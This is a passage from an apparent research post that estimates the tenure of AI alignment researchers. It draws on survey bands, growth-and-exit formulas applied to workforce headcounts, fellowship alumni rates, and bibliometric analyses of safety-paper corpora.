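| Event counted as the start | Date | Tenure in March 2024 | Band |
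|---|---|---|---|
| First serious reading about alignment | September 2019 | 4.5 years | Two years or more |
| First unpaid research project | January 2022 | 2.2 years | Two years or more |
| First research grant | January 2023 | 1.2 years | Between one and two years |
| First full-time job | September 2023 | 0.5 years | One year or less |

This person could honestly choose any of the three bands. The career is not unusual, since many people read about alignment for years before they have a paid job in it, and often do a training programme in between.

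Small differences in interpretation could have a large effect on the totals. Suppose all of AE Studio's respondents counted from their first unpaid involvement and each found paid work exactly a year later. Only those who reported more than two years would then have more than a year of paid experience, so counting only paid work would reduce the share with over a year's experience from 75% to about 40%. The share with at least two years of paid work would be lower still, but the published bands are too wide to show by how much.

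The companion survey gives some reason to think that respondents used a broad definition. In that survey, AE Studio recorded how many years people had been involved in EA, and about 65% had been involved for two years or more. That question is about belonging to a community, and AE Studio designed the two surveys in largely the same way. If alignment researchers understood their question similarly, their answers overstate the time they had spent on research.

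Some people might instead understate their experience. A professor who had worked on robustness for ten years and began to call it alignment in 2023 could reasonably answer "one year". That would be correct for involvement with the alignment community but would leave out a decade of relevant research. Such people are probably rare in a sample recruited on LessWrong, so counting from an early start is likely the more common problem.

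Calendar years also don't measure how much someone worked. AE Studio's account of the donations mentions both part-time and full-time researchers. Someone who has spent two days a week on alignment for three years has done the equivalent of 1.2 years of full-time work. That person would still fall in a higher tenure band than a colleague who has worked full-time for 18 months.

### Other community surveys

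No other community survey provides a tenure figure comparable with AE Studio's. The LessWrong census has the most similar population, since it covers users of the site where the company recruited. *2025 Unofficial LW Community Census Request for Comments* (2025) outlines 16 sections and about 95 questions, including three on work and education and 15 that ask for probability estimates. None of the sections is about careers in AI safety. The launch post, *2025 Unofficial LessWrong Census/Survey* (2025), lists finding out who uses the site and belongs to the community among the main reasons to take part.

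Earlier rounds of the census asked respondents how many years ago they had found the community, and in 2023 the average was six. Most respondents were not alignment researchers, so this average doesn't directly measure time in the field. But it does suggest how long a tenure researchers who came to alignment through LessWrong could report if they counted from the day they discovered the site.

The EA Survey has a similar limitation. The research organisation Rethink Priorities planned reports from its *EA Survey 2024* on demographics, how people get involved, the causes they favour, sources of information about the community, and geography. These subjects may help explain how some people reach alignment, but length of involvement in EA is a poor measure of years spent in alignment research. Someone may have donated to global health charities for a decade before moving into AI safety last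 year, and an alignment researcher may have no connection with EA.

Surveys of alignment researchers have mostly asked about things other than time in the field. In *What is the alignment community thinking*, from 2026, the research group CaML put 14 statements to a panel of 14 researchers in the first of two stages. The survey covers topics such as the value of benchmarks and what highly advanced AI would mean for animals. CaML describes it as an initial probe meant to start a discussion. Even if it had recorded when each panellist entered the field, 14 people would be far too few to estimate how tenure is distributed across the field.

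*Results from a survey on tool use and workflows in alignment* covers an older survey, which opened in March 2022 and had 22 responses. The organisers wanted to build AI tools for alignment researchers, so they asked where respondents worked, how they spent their time and which software they used. About half mainly published their research on the Alignment Forum. The write-up gives no figures for years in the field, so there is no baseline from before ChatGPT to compare with AE Studio's results.

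*Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* uses data from two other surveys that might look relevant. AI Safety Support, an organisation that helped people enter the field, ran one of them in early 2021. It was aimed at people who wanted to enter the field, many of whom had yet to start. Its organiser estimated from the timing of the responses that about half came from the audience of Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. As with the message in AI Safety Camp's Slack workspace, a single channel may have had a large influence on who took part.

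The second data set comes from AI Impacts' 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers. In the analysis, researchers with up to five years of experience were more sympathetic to alignment research than those with more. Experience here means time in a research career, not tenure.

A census that collects CVs could avoid some of the uncertainty about start dates. *Fill out this census of everyone interested in reducing catastrophic risks from AI* is aimed at people who work in AI safety or would like to. It requires only a name, an email address, and a LinkedIn profile or CV. An analyst could use the job dates in a CV to calculate tenure under several definitions. But the organisers collect this information for more than 100 potential employers and co-founders, so people looking for a new position have more reason to respond than researchers who have been content in the same job for years.

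## What the field's growth implies about tenure

If a field doubles in three years, at least half of its members joined in that time. McAleese's *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates that the field grew from about 300 FTEs in 2022 to 604 in 2025, based mostly on lists of organisations. If everyone from 2022 stayed, the other 304 (50%) are newcomers. If some left, newcomers replaced them and the share is higher. Unlike AE Studio's survey, this calculation doesn't depend on who reads LessWrong or how people remember their start dates.

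Inferring tenure from growth requires two counts of the same population. A part-time researcher who goes full-time increases the full-time-equivalent total without anyone joining the field. If McAleese overlooked a robustness group in 2022 but listed it in 2025, its members would look like newcomers.

### The formula

Suppose a field of *N* people grows by a fraction *g* every year, while a fraction *x* of the people present at the start of each year leave by the end of it. After *t* years the field has *N* × (1 + *g*)^*t* members. Of the original *N*, only *N* × (1 − *x*)^*t* are still there. Dividing one by the other gives

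> share of today's members who were present *t* years ago = ((1 − *x*) / (1 + *g*))^*t*

Everyone else has a tenure of less than *t* years. *N* cancels out, so fields with the same growth and exit rates have the same mix of tenures, whatever their size. Setting the share to one half and solving for *t* gives the median tenure, ln 2 / ln((1 + *g*) / (1 − *x*)).

Before it can grow, the field has to replace the people who leave. At 21% growth and 10% exits, a field of 600 takes on 186 people in a year, 126 to grow and 60 as replacements.

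McAleese estimates growth but not turnover or tenure, so the shares below are calculations, and the exit rates are assumptions.

| Yearly growth | Yearly exits | Tenure under 2 years | Tenure under 3 years | Median tenure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21% | 0% | 32% | 44% | 3.6 years |
| 21% | 10% | 45% | 59% | 2.3 years |
| 21% | 23% | 60% | 74% | 1.5 years |
| 26% | 0% | 37% | 50% | 3.0 years |
| 26% | 10% | 49% | 64% | 2.1 years |
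| 41% | 10% | 59% | 74% | 1.5 years |

The 21% comes from an exponential curve that McAleese fitted to his estimates for 2010 to 2025, so it describes the whole period rather than the last three years. Growing from 300 to 604 in three years requires annual growth of 26%. The 41% is the growth between 2021 and 2023 in his reconstruction of past years.

### How many people leave

Nobody has measured exits from alignment research directly, but data on fellowship alumni allow a rough estimate. According to MATS, 80% of those who finished its programme before 2025 now work on AI safety or security. If they finished two years earlier on average, about 11% left each year; if three years, about 7%. *Where do AI safety fellows go?* also puts the share at roughly 80%, across nine fellowships, though Clay calls the result more directional than conclusive. An annual exit rate of 10% is therefore reasonable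 for people who got into a competitive fellowship, but it may be wrong for professors or staff at AI companies.

The only exits in McAleese's table are three closures in 2024, which removed 25 FTEs. Closures are a poor guide to how many people left the field, because staff can move to another safety organisation when theirs closes, or leave the field while theirs stays open. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the three, reappears on his non-technical list as an advocacy group with five FTEs. Anyone who moved from its research to its advocacy stopped being an alignment researcher but still works on AI safety.

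The formula also assumes that people are equally likely to leave whatever their tenure, which is probably false. In a cohort of fellows whose funding MATS extended in spring 2024, 17% had not found work by that December. Some may have found jobs later, but a researcher with ten years in the field is less likely to be out of work.

If newcomers leave more often than veterans, the formula overstates the share of newcomers. Given these headcounts, the share depends only on how many of the 2022 members left, because someone who joined in 2023 and left in 2024 appears in neither the 2022 count nor the 2025 count. If the 2022 members left at 10% a year, 219 of the 300 would remain and 64% of the 2025 field would be newcomers. At 5% a year, 257 would remain and the share would be 57%. Even if none of them left, the share would be 50%.

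More people could also be leaving the field than the alumni figures suggest. *What happens after we bring people into AI safety* (2026) argues that the field counts applications, placements and new organisations but rarely checks what happens to people afterwards. It cites a survey of around 80 people working on AI safety, animal welfare and other causes, 45% of whom had considered cutting back or leaving. The respondents chose to take part, and many people who consider leaving a job stay, so the 45% can't be converted into an exit rate.

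### Rebuilding the years between the counts

McAleese drew his growth curve by giving each organisation its present size in every year since it was founded, rather than counting the field each year. Google DeepMind, for example, has 30 safety FTEs in 2010, the year the company started. A reader who had been around in 2015 remembered at most 30 people doing research on existential risk from AI that year, while the model's figure was about 50. McAleese agreed that his figure was too high and said this was because he had kept the sizes constant.

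He suggested that it might be more realistic to assume each organisation started with one FTE and grew linearly, as he had done in 2022, though this would be wrong for organisations that grow quickly and then level off. Both methods work with his current table. In the last column here, closed organisations reach their listed size in the year they closed.

| Year | FTEs at constant size | Growth on previous year | FTEs with straight-line growth | Growth on previous year |
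|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 154 | | 80 | |
| 2021 | 264 | 71% | 104 | 30% |
| 2022 | 386 | 46% | 158 | 52% |
| 2023 | 522 | 35% | 245 | 55% |
| 2024 | 580 | 11% | 375 | 53% |
| 2025 | 604 | 4% | 604 | 61% |

Growth nearly stops after 2023 if each organisation's size is held constant, but stays above 50% if organisations are assumed to grow in a straight line. Both versions use the same organisations and 2025 sizes, so the difference comes entirely from the assumption about how they grew. The slowdown is at least partly artificial, because with constant sizes the total can grow only when someone founds an organisation, and McAleese compiled his list in September 2025, so it can't include any founded later that year.

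Google DeepMind reports that its main team for existential risk from AI grew by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% in 2024 up to August, when it had 30 to 50 people depending on where one draws the boundaries. At the start of 2023 the team was therefore about half as large (1 / (1.39 × 1.37) = 53%), so at least 47% of its members in August 2024 had joined since then. The share new to alignment may be lower, because some recruits will have come from other safety organisations. McAleese's model assumes constant sizes, so it includes none of this growth.

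More recent growth in safety work at Google would be hard to see in any list of teams. Shah and Farquhar (2026) write in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that their team did much of the work on Google's framework for severe AI risks in 2024, and that this work is now spread across a huge number of teams. An engineer on one of those teams may have worked at Google for ten years but in safety for only six months. Counting such people as part of the field would probably raise the share of newcomers to safety without adding many people who are early in their careers.

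In *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025), Ryan Kidd of MATS reports that deployed research talent is growing by 25% a year, close to the 26% between McAleese's two headcounts. But Kidd gives the figure alongside application numbers for MATS and doesn't say whether it covers the whole field. McAleese also used data from Kidd for his list, so the two estimates may not be fully independent.

### If the 2022 count was too low

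McAleese has revised his figures for past years upwards before, so his 2022 figure may be too low. If the field was larger in 2022, fewer of its 2025 members have probably joined since. The next table keeps the 2025 total at 604 and changes only the 2022 figure.

| FTEs in 2022 | Basis | Newcomers since 2022, no exits | Newcomers since 2022, 10% exits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 158 | 2025 list with straight-line growth | 74% | 81% |
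| 220 | 2022 headcount, organisations only | 64% | 73% |
| 300 | 2022 headcount | 50% | 64% |
| 386 | 2025 list at constant size | 36% | 53% |
| 450 | 2022 headcount raised by half | 25% | 46% |

The figure of 158 is probably too low. McAleese counted about 220 people at organisations in 2022, from a shorter list, so organisations on the whole must have grown faster in their first years than linear growth would imply. 386 is probably too high for the organisations on his list, given how much Google DeepMind's team has grown. Between these two figures, the share of newcomers ranges from 36% to 74% if nobody left. With 10% exits, newcomers are a majority for every figure in the table except 450.

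The last row assumes that McAleese missed 150 people in 2022 and nobody in 2025. If he missed the same proportion in both years, the ratio between the counts and the share of newcomers stay the same. For example, if the true counts were 50% higher than his in both years, the field would have grown from 450 to 906 people, and about 50% would still be newcomers.

The minimum share of newcomers would change if the people he missed entered the field earlier or later than those he counted. If 300 academics had worked on safety throughout the period without appearing on either list, the field would have grown from 600 to 904, and the minimum share would fall from 50% to 34%. If the same 300 had all taken up safety after 2022, it would rise to 67%. Krueger's account of professors coming round to alignment after 2020 suggests that both groups exist, but it includes no numbers.

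The same arithmetic limits how many of today's researchers could have been in the field when GPT-3 appeared in 2020. If the organisations on McAleese's list were already their 2025 size, they had 154 FTEs in 2020, or 25% of the 2025 total. If they grew in a straight line, they had 80, or 13%. If 10% of these people left each year, the shares fall to 15% and 8%. The published bands in AE Studio's survey show only that the share was no higher than 40% in early 2024. The true share could be higher than the estimates based on McAleese's list, because of long-serving academics and independent researchers outside it.

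### Comparison with the survey

In the survey by Berg and colleagues, about 60% of respondents had been in the field for less than two years. At 21% annual growth, the formula puts that share at 32% if nobody leaves and 45% if 10% leave each year. Reaching 60% would take exits of about 23% a year, faster growth just before the survey, or a sample that overrepresented newcomers.

An annual exit rate of 23% is hard to reconcile with the alumni figures. At that rate, only 59% of people would still be in the field after two years, while MATS reports 80% for its alumni. Fellows may stay longer than other entrants, but they would have to stay much longer to explain the gap.

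It is more plausible that the field grew faster than its long-run rate of 21% a year in the two years before the survey, which began in early 2022. If each of McAleese's organisations stayed the same size, their combined staff grew from 264 FTEs in 2021 to 522 in 2023, or 41% a year. With 10% of staff leaving each year, 59% of the people there in 2023 would have arrived in the previous two years, almost exactly the survey result. If each organisation instead grew in a straight line, the share would be 66%.

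A sample that over-represents newcomers could also produce the 60% figure. Even if only 45% of researchers had under two years in the field, the survey would show 60% as long as newcomers were almost twice as likely as others to respond. That could easily happen in a survey that spread through forums and a training programme's chat group. The number of people hoping to join the field is also growing faster than the number of jobs in it, since applications for MATS fellowships rise by 80% a year according to *AI safety undervalues founders*. A survey open to anyone associated with alignment would include some of these people. We can't tell from the 60% alone whether fast growth or a skewed sample produced it.

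AE Studio found that about 31 of the 124 respondents were in their first year and about 43 in their second. If a field takes in more people each year than the year before, its first-year group should be the larger one, whatever the pattern of exits, because the second-year group started out smaller and has since lost members. With steady growth of 21% and exits of 23%, about 45 respondents would have been in their first year and 29 in their second.

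With so few people, chance could explain why the second-year group came out larger if the two groups were really equal in size, but it is unlikely to produce 31 and 43 when 45 and 29 were expected. Recruitment might also have peaked in 2022, though both versions of McAleese's table imply more recruits in 2023 than in 2022 if exits were steady.

The two remaining explanations concern the survey. People in their first year may not have responded because they were reluctant to call themselves alignment researchers, or respondents may have counted early reading as time in the field. Either would make the survey understate how new researchers are, which would counteract any general bias towards newcomers. Separating these effects would require each researcher's start date, recorded in the same way for everyone.

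## What author affiliations and publication records show

Publication records could show when researchers entered the field, which surveys and headcounts don't. Analysts have so far counted AI safety papers or mapped who writes with whom, but nobody appears to have used the papers to measure how long their authors have been in the field. The existing studies suggest that far more people write safety papers than work at safety organisations, but the numbers depend heavily on which papers an analyst includes.

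### From papers to people

The choice of corpus affects which researchers a publication analysis counts. Conference proceedings leave out people who write only forum posts, and a list of famous safety papers favours people who have been in the field longer.

The analyst then has to decide which papers belong to the same person. If software splits one researcher's papers between two records, the later record looks like a newcomer's. If it merges two people who share a name, a first-year student can appear to have a professor's publication record. *The many faces of mobility* (Robinson-Garcia, Sugimoto and colleagues, 2018) used such software to follow nearly 16 million scientists between countries. The software grouped papers by clues such as email address, co-authors and affiliation, so it was less likely to recognise people who had changed affiliation, and the analysts expected to underestimate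 how many had moved. It also tended to split the papers of authors with East Asian names between records. A study of people who moved into alignment would face the same problem, since a change of field often brings a new employer, new co-authors and new topics.

Affiliations can be hard to classify. Suppose a doctoral student at Berkeley writes a paper during a MATS fellowship, with a mentor from Google DeepMind. The student could list the university, MATS or both, and an analyst could classify the paper as academic, nonprofit or industrial. Even a correct affiliation is weak evidence of experience, because a first-year doctoral student and a professor can list the same university.

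Averaging over authorships rather than people counts someone with ten papers ten times. This would make the field look more experienced, because prolific authors have usually been publishing for longer.

### A co-authorship network built from 200 papers

*What holds AI safety together?*, a paper by social-science doctoral students, draws on a hand-picked corpus of 200 papers meant to represent what practitioners regard as the canon. The students started from landmark papers and added others they found through X, LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and Google Scholar searches for prominent researchers. They checked the result against four reading lists, including the references in a textbook by Dan Hendrycks and the syllabus of Boaz Barak's AI safety course at Harvard. The 200 papers have 1,815 authors at 363 institutions.

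The sample has about nine distinct authors for every paper, and the average author list must be longer than that because some people wrote several papers. *Behind the Paper Explosion* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) gives an average of 4.75 authors for computer-science preprints from 2023 to 2025. Much of the sample therefore comes from long author lists, which can include engineers who have worked on safety only once.

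The students linked every two authors who had written a paper together. Each link from a paper with *n* authors has a weight of 1/√(*n* − 1), so that papers with many authors don't dominate the network. A link from a two-author paper has a weight of 1, and a link from a 50-author paper has a weight of 1/7. The correction is only partial, because each author on the 50-author paper has 49 links, whose weights add up to 7.

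To find the people who connect the network, the students used betweenness centrality. If Ana has written with Ben, and Ben with Chloe, but Ana has never written with Chloe, the shortest chain of co-authors from Ana to Chloe runs through Ben. An author's betweenness adds up such cases:

> betweenness of an author = sum, over all pairs of other authors, of the share of shortest paths between the pair that run through this author

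Over 95% of the authors belong to a single connected network. Fewer than 10% had several affiliations across their papers, but they made up over 60% of the top quarter by betweenness, which measures how often an author lies on the shortest paths between others. Most authors with several affiliations had moved mid-career, rather than as graduate students going to a company or nonprofit after their first academic papers.

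A quarter of 1,815 authors is about 454, and 60% of 454 is 272, but fewer than 182 authors had several affiliations. These figures can be reconciled if at least three-quarters of authors have a betweenness of zero. The 75th percentile is then also zero, and only authors with a positive score are above it. There could be at most about 300 of them. Anyone with a single paper would be expected to score zero, because their co-authors are all directly linked to each other.

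If this explanation is right, it weakens the finding. An author needs at least two papers in the corpus both to score above zero and to show different affiliations across papers. Authors with several papers would therefore be common in both groups even if changing institution had no effect on an author's place in the network. The students say the pattern holds whatever threshold they use, but higher thresholds also favour people with many papers. A fairer test would compare only authors with at least two papers.

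*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* reports that, in its network of safety and ethics authors, the 1% with the most connections lay on 58% of the shortest paths between the two communities. When the analysts randomly shuffled the "safety" and "ethics" labels, the figure was still 53%. Most of this group's apparent role in linking the communities therefore came from the shape of the network, in which a few people have a great many co-authors.

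The result about mid-career movers is also weak evidence about converts. The students took affiliations from the papers in the corpus, which are all about safety. A person with two affiliations had therefore written about safety at both places, like someone who left a Berkeley alignment group for Anthropic. A physicist who moved into alignment last year would have only the new affiliation. Even if all the movers had long careers behind them, they would be less than a tenth of the authors.

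### Missing fellowships and borrowed mentors

The students also drew a network of institutions, with stronger links where more people on each side worked together. If two institutions have *a* and *b* authors on a paper, the link has a weight of ln(1 + *a* × *b*). A ten-author paper split five and five gives 3.3, and one split nine and one gives 2.3. Elite universities ranked highest in eigenvector centrality, which is higher for institutions linked to well-connected institutions. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had the most papers but ranked much lower, and the students concluded that these companies were more insular.

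A reader objected that 200 papers was a small corpus and asked if it included all the papers that fellowship programmes had contributed to. MATS alone had contributed to about 185. The reader estimated that adding the papers listed on these programmes' websites would bring the total to 400 or 500. The reader also suggested that universities might have looked so central because fellowships borrow mentors from other institutions.

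The students agreed that the prominence of universities might be an artefact. They added that fellows might list their graduate programme as their affiliation, so an analyst would credit a university with work done elsewhere. They promised to check how common this was, and how many authors with several affiliations were mentors or had fellowship connections.

Only one of these two problems biases estimates of experience. Listing a fellow under a university doesn't change their first paper or their measured time in the field. But a fellow whose paper is missing from the corpus isn't counted at all, and leaving out these newcomers makes the authors look more experienced as a group than they are. The choice of canonical papers probably has the same effect, because papers from last year have had little time to become canonical.

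Other readers wanted a much larger corpus. One pointed out that about 5,000 papers cite "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a 2016 research agenda in the corpus, and would represent a far bigger population than the canon. Thieser, who posted the study, agreed that a corpus based on citations would capture more people. But she wrote that citations would be hard to weigh fairly in such a fast-moving field and are more ambiguous than a decision to write a paper together. The students planned to eventually compare their results with a larger corpus, though they worried that selecting papers by keyword would distort a fragmented field.

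### From database searches to conference trackers

Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, searched three databases for publications from 1985 to 2019 on 11 topics, including interpretability, fairness and value alignment. They adjusted their queries until about 90% of the results were relevant, and found that research had grown markedly since 2015. But the search was broad. The journal with the most technical papers was *Expert Systems with Applications*, with 249, and fuzzy systems, an older branch of AI, was among the most common keywords. They warned that much of the interesting work appeared only in preprints and blog posts, and that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had decided not to publish most of its research.

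*Researching Alignment Research* (Kirchner et al., 2022) combined preprints and Alignment Forum posts in one corpus. It found a fast-growing field in which most researchers had written fewer than five articles. The apparent drop in output after 2019 was an artifact of the hand-built list that some of the papers came from. Anyone using such a list to work out when researchers entered the field would miss many of the newest ones.

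More recent projects have used language models to sort papers in bulk. *Mind the Gap!* started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences held between 2020 and 2025 and kept the 11,831 that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords. In a test on hand-labelled papers, the safety keywords caught 91% of the safety papers but also flagged 41% of the papers that weren't about safety. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash was therefore used to judge each remaining paper by its title and abstract. It agreed with two human annotators 91% and 94% of the time, and it cut the corpus to 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. Only 2,874 of these papers matched safety keywords alone, while 2,959 matched ethics keywords alone and 609 matched both.

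*How much of ML research is about AI safety?* covers three large machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. Its authors had a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek read the title and abstract of all 55,794 papers accepted from 2019 to 2026. The model classified 2,328 of them as AI safety, with a rapid rise over the period:

| Year | Papers on safety | All accepted papers | Safety's share |
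|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026, without NeurIPS | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026), a similar analysis of ten conferences, shows the same trend with higher counts, from 34 safety papers in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025. Silva calls the definitions given to the language model the main design decision. They limit safety to work on highly capable systems and put robustness and explanation for narrow or already deployed models in a separate class. The robustness professor could therefore be left out of this corpus but included in the one for *Mind the Gap!*, whose safety keywords include "AI robustness" and "explainability".

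AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference devoted solely to it. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) therefore adds work from 35 prominent labs and individual researchers, including preprints from their websites, to an earlier collection of peer-reviewed safety papers. The resulting corpus includes people who don't publish at conferences, but mostly those who work at a well-known lab or with a well-known researcher.

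The largest count comes from *Still a drop in the bucket*, by the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University. It estimates that about 45,000 articles related to AI safety appeared between 2018 and 2023. ETO trained a model to find them in a database of hundreds of millions of articles, using a deliberately broad definition, and counted only articles with English titles and abstracts. The previous edition, *The state of global AI safety research*, listed notable clusters of articles on algorithmic fairness, gender bias and data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the data a model learns from.

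| Corpus | Years | Source of papers | Method of selection | Safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *What holds AI safety together?* | 2015–2025 | Landmark papers and reading lists | By hand | 200 |
| Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh | To July 2025 | Earlier collection, 35 labs and researchers | By hand | 1,780 |
| Silva | 2020–2025 | 10 conferences | Language model | 2,182 |
| *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* | 2019–2026 | 3 conferences | Language model | 2,328 |
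| *Mind the Gap!* | 2020–2025 | 12 conferences | Keywords, then language model | 2,874, plus 609 mixed with ethics |
| ETO | 2018–2023 | General research database | Trained classifier | About 45,000 |

ETO's two editions also show how unstable affiliation data can be. The earlier edition found American authors on 40% of safety articles from 2017 to 2022, and the later one found them on 30% of articles from 2018 to 2023. Five of the six years overlap. A rough calculation, assuming steady growth in the earlier years, shows that if the figures for the shared years had stayed the same, only about 14% of the articles added for 2023 could have had an American author. It is more likely that ETO's classifier or affiliation data changed than that the share fell so suddenly, since some articles have no affiliation data.

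### Where the extra papers come from

Between 2022 and 2025, the number of safety papers at the three conferences rose from 48 to 744, more than fifteenfold. McAleese's estimate of the technical workforce only doubled over the same period. If people at safety organisations had written all the extra papers, each would have had to publish nearly eight times as much.

Research on computer science as a whole suggests that the number of authors grew instead. Li and colleagues divide the credit for each paper equally among its authors, so a person with one four-author paper gets a quarter of a paper. The total number of papers then equals the number of authors multiplied by their average credit:

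> papers in a year = active authors × average papers per author

By one estimate, the number of authors accounts for 98.9% of the growth in computer-science preprints between 2022 and 2025 (measured in logarithms), and output per author accounts for 1.1%. The split may be different in safety research, but output per author would have to grow much more there to explain a fifteenfold rise in papers.

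Many of the new authors seem to work outside safety organisations. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* searched the full text of the safety papers for ties to a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. It found ties in 5 of the 9 papers from 2019, but in only 150 (16%) of the 954 papers from 2026 whose text could be retrieved. It estimates that the search missed about 10% of affiliations with organisations, and correcting for that would raise the 2026 share only to about 17%. Organisations missing from the list could raise it further. Still, the paper concludes that most of the growth comes from researchers outside the dedicated safety community, which supports the readers who told McAleese that he was overlooking academics.

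In the same search, the rule for crediting papers greatly affects which organisations rank highest and how many safety authors seem to be fellows. When the team credited each paper to the organisation that had led it, MATS came first with 48 papers, ahead of the Canadian institute Mila with 46 and Google DeepMind with 42. They credited fellowships even if a paper mentioned them only in its acknowledgements, but credited a company only if its employees had led the paper. They were also less strict about crediting papers to organisations that weren't companies, which inflated Mila's total. When they counted any affiliation, Google DeepMind appeared on 107 papers, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51.

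Author counts probably overstate the number of alignment researchers. The corpus of *Mind the Gap!* has 3.2 different authors for every paper. At that ratio, the 744 safety papers of 2025 would have had about 2,400 authors, four times McAleese's count of full-time equivalents, but many of them probably spent most of the year on other subjects. Of the 9,634 authors in the corpus whose papers were purely about safety, 8,401 (87%) had written just one. Some were students publishing for the first time, and others may have been professors with a hundred papers on other topics. The corpus doesn't show which were which, because it leaves out their work on other subjects.

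High turnover is also normal in computer science. According to Li and colleagues, about two thirds of the people who posted a computer-science preprint in 2025 had posted their first after 2021. More than half of the authors active in 2021 posted nothing in 2025. A safety literature written mostly by newcomers would therefore be much like the rest of computer science.

### Dating each author's entry

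Measuring authors' time in the field would require their complete publication records, including papers on other subjects. Researchers who study scientists' careers have already worked out most of the method. Robinson-Garcia and colleagues measured academic age from the year of a scientist's first publication and used the affiliation on that publication as the scientist's academic origin. They used "migrants" for scientists who cut ties with their country of origin and "travellers" for those who added a new country while keeping the old one. Travellers made up 73% of those who had moved.

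The distinction between migrants and travellers would be useful for alignment, with fields in place of countries. A vision researcher who has switched entirely to alignment would be a migrant, and one who writes an occasional safety paper would be a traveller. If travellers are as common between fields as between countries, a count of everyone with a safety paper would consist largely of people who mainly work in other fields.

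Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026) tracked movement between fields in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, using 7.2 million computer-science papers. For each year an author published, they labelled the author as AI, systems or theory, depending on which field most of the author's papers were in. They counted a change of label between one active year and the next as a move. They recorded 918,862 moves, 54% of them into AI, and measured tenure as the number of active years since the last move. They checked a sample of 100 authors by hand and found that the database had matched 96% to the right papers.

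One publication study describes the people who move into AI as mid-career, with the probability of a move peaking at an academic age of 31.8, or nearly 32 years after a first publication. Someone at that stage is usually over 50, so the label "mid-career" in a publication study needs to be checked against how the study defines age. The data also can't identify people who joined alignment from other parts of machine learning, since both count as AI. An analyst would have to add a separate label for safety.

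The rule for assigning labels affects the date of entry, as an invented researcher shows:

| Year | Papers on computer vision | Papers on AI safety | Label by majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–2021 | 20 | 0 | Vision |
| 2022 | 3 | 1 | Vision |
| 2023 | 2 | 1 | Vision |
| 2024 | 1 | 2 | Safety |
| 2025 | 1 | 3 | Safety |

This researcher entered the field in 2022 if entry is dated by the first safety paper, or in 2024 under the majority rule, so their tenure at the end of 2025 would be three years or one. Under both rules, their academic age is 13 and their prior field is computer vision, so the record clearly shows that they moved into safety from another field. A corpus of only safety papers would have missed this.

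Li and colleagues have shown that this kind of matching works on a large scale. They linked people who posted a first computer-science preprint to their earlier publications in other databases. They sorted these people into four groups: those who had published in computer science before, those who had published only in other fields, those with no earlier record, and those who couldn't be matched. Roughly three quarters of the newcomers from 2010 to 2024 had published something before. If the same were true of safety, most people with a first safety paper would have some research experience, though it might amount to only one earlier paper.

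Nobody appears to have published such an analysis for safety authors, although much of the data is available. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* has a public list of 2,328 safety papers, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh have released their annotated corpora. An analyst could look up each author in a general database, find their first paper on any subject and their first on safety, and classify the work in between.

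### What a first paper misses

The conference counts allow a rough estimate of when current authors published their first safety paper. From 2019 to 2022, the three conferences accepted 114 safety papers, which had at most about 540 authors at 4.75 per paper. The 1,743 safety papers of 2025 and 2026 would have about 5,600 authors at 3.2 per paper. By this measure, even if every early author was still publishing, more than 90% of current authors entered after 2022.

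McAleese's headcounts imply a much lower share of newcomers, between 50% and 64% of the 2025 workforce if up to 10% of people left each year. Part of the difference is real, because the conference figures include many academics whom McAleese didn't count and who may have taken up safety recently. But a first conference paper is also a late and unreliable sign that someone has entered the field.

If everyone published their first paper exactly a year after starting work, dating their start by that paper would understate their tenure by a year and miss everyone in their first year. People in their first year make up 29% of a field that grows by 26% and loses 10% of its members each year.

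Some researchers write a lot without publishing a conference paper. *Unintentional AI safety research* suggests that much safety writing may go to the Alignment Forum, citing the 2022 survey in which about half of respondents called it their main outlet. In conference records, a researcher who posted on the forum for years before first submitting to a conference in 2024 would appear to have joined the field that year. Christiano was active on LessWrong from 2010, well before any of the conference corpora begin. Including forum posts and preprints would correct many such dates, but would require deciding which posts count as research.

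Publication records don't show when people who never publish entered the field. These people include engineers who build safety systems inside companies, and theorists at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute during the years when it kept most of its work private. Robinson-Garcia and colleagues had a similar problem with scientists who published nothing after moving abroad, because their publication records didn't show the move.

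Another limit is that the *Mind the Gap!* and Silva corpora both begin in 2020, so someone who had been writing about safety since 2015 would appear to have entered the field in 2020 at the earliest. GPT-3 came out that year, so every author would seem to have arrived in the language-model period unless the analyst also searched for older papers.

Searching further back can produce the opposite error and overstate how long someone has been in the field. A classifier that reads old abstracts may label a 2013 paper on robustness as safety research, even though its author had never heard of alignment and became interested in it only ten years later. By 2026, the record would show 13 years in the field, when the author had worked on the technical problem for that long but had joined the field only about three years earlier.

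## What career profiles and alumni records show

Career profiles list dated jobs and degrees, even for people who have never published a paper. So far, analysts have used them mostly to track alumni of safety fellowships, about 80% of whom seem to work in AI safety. That figure depends on which alumni the analysts could find and what they counted as safety work. It also leaves out everyone who entered the field without a fellowship.

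### From a list of jobs to a tenure

You can work out a researcher's career age almost directly from the dates on their LinkedIn profile, but to calculate their tenure you first have to decide which of their jobs were safety work.

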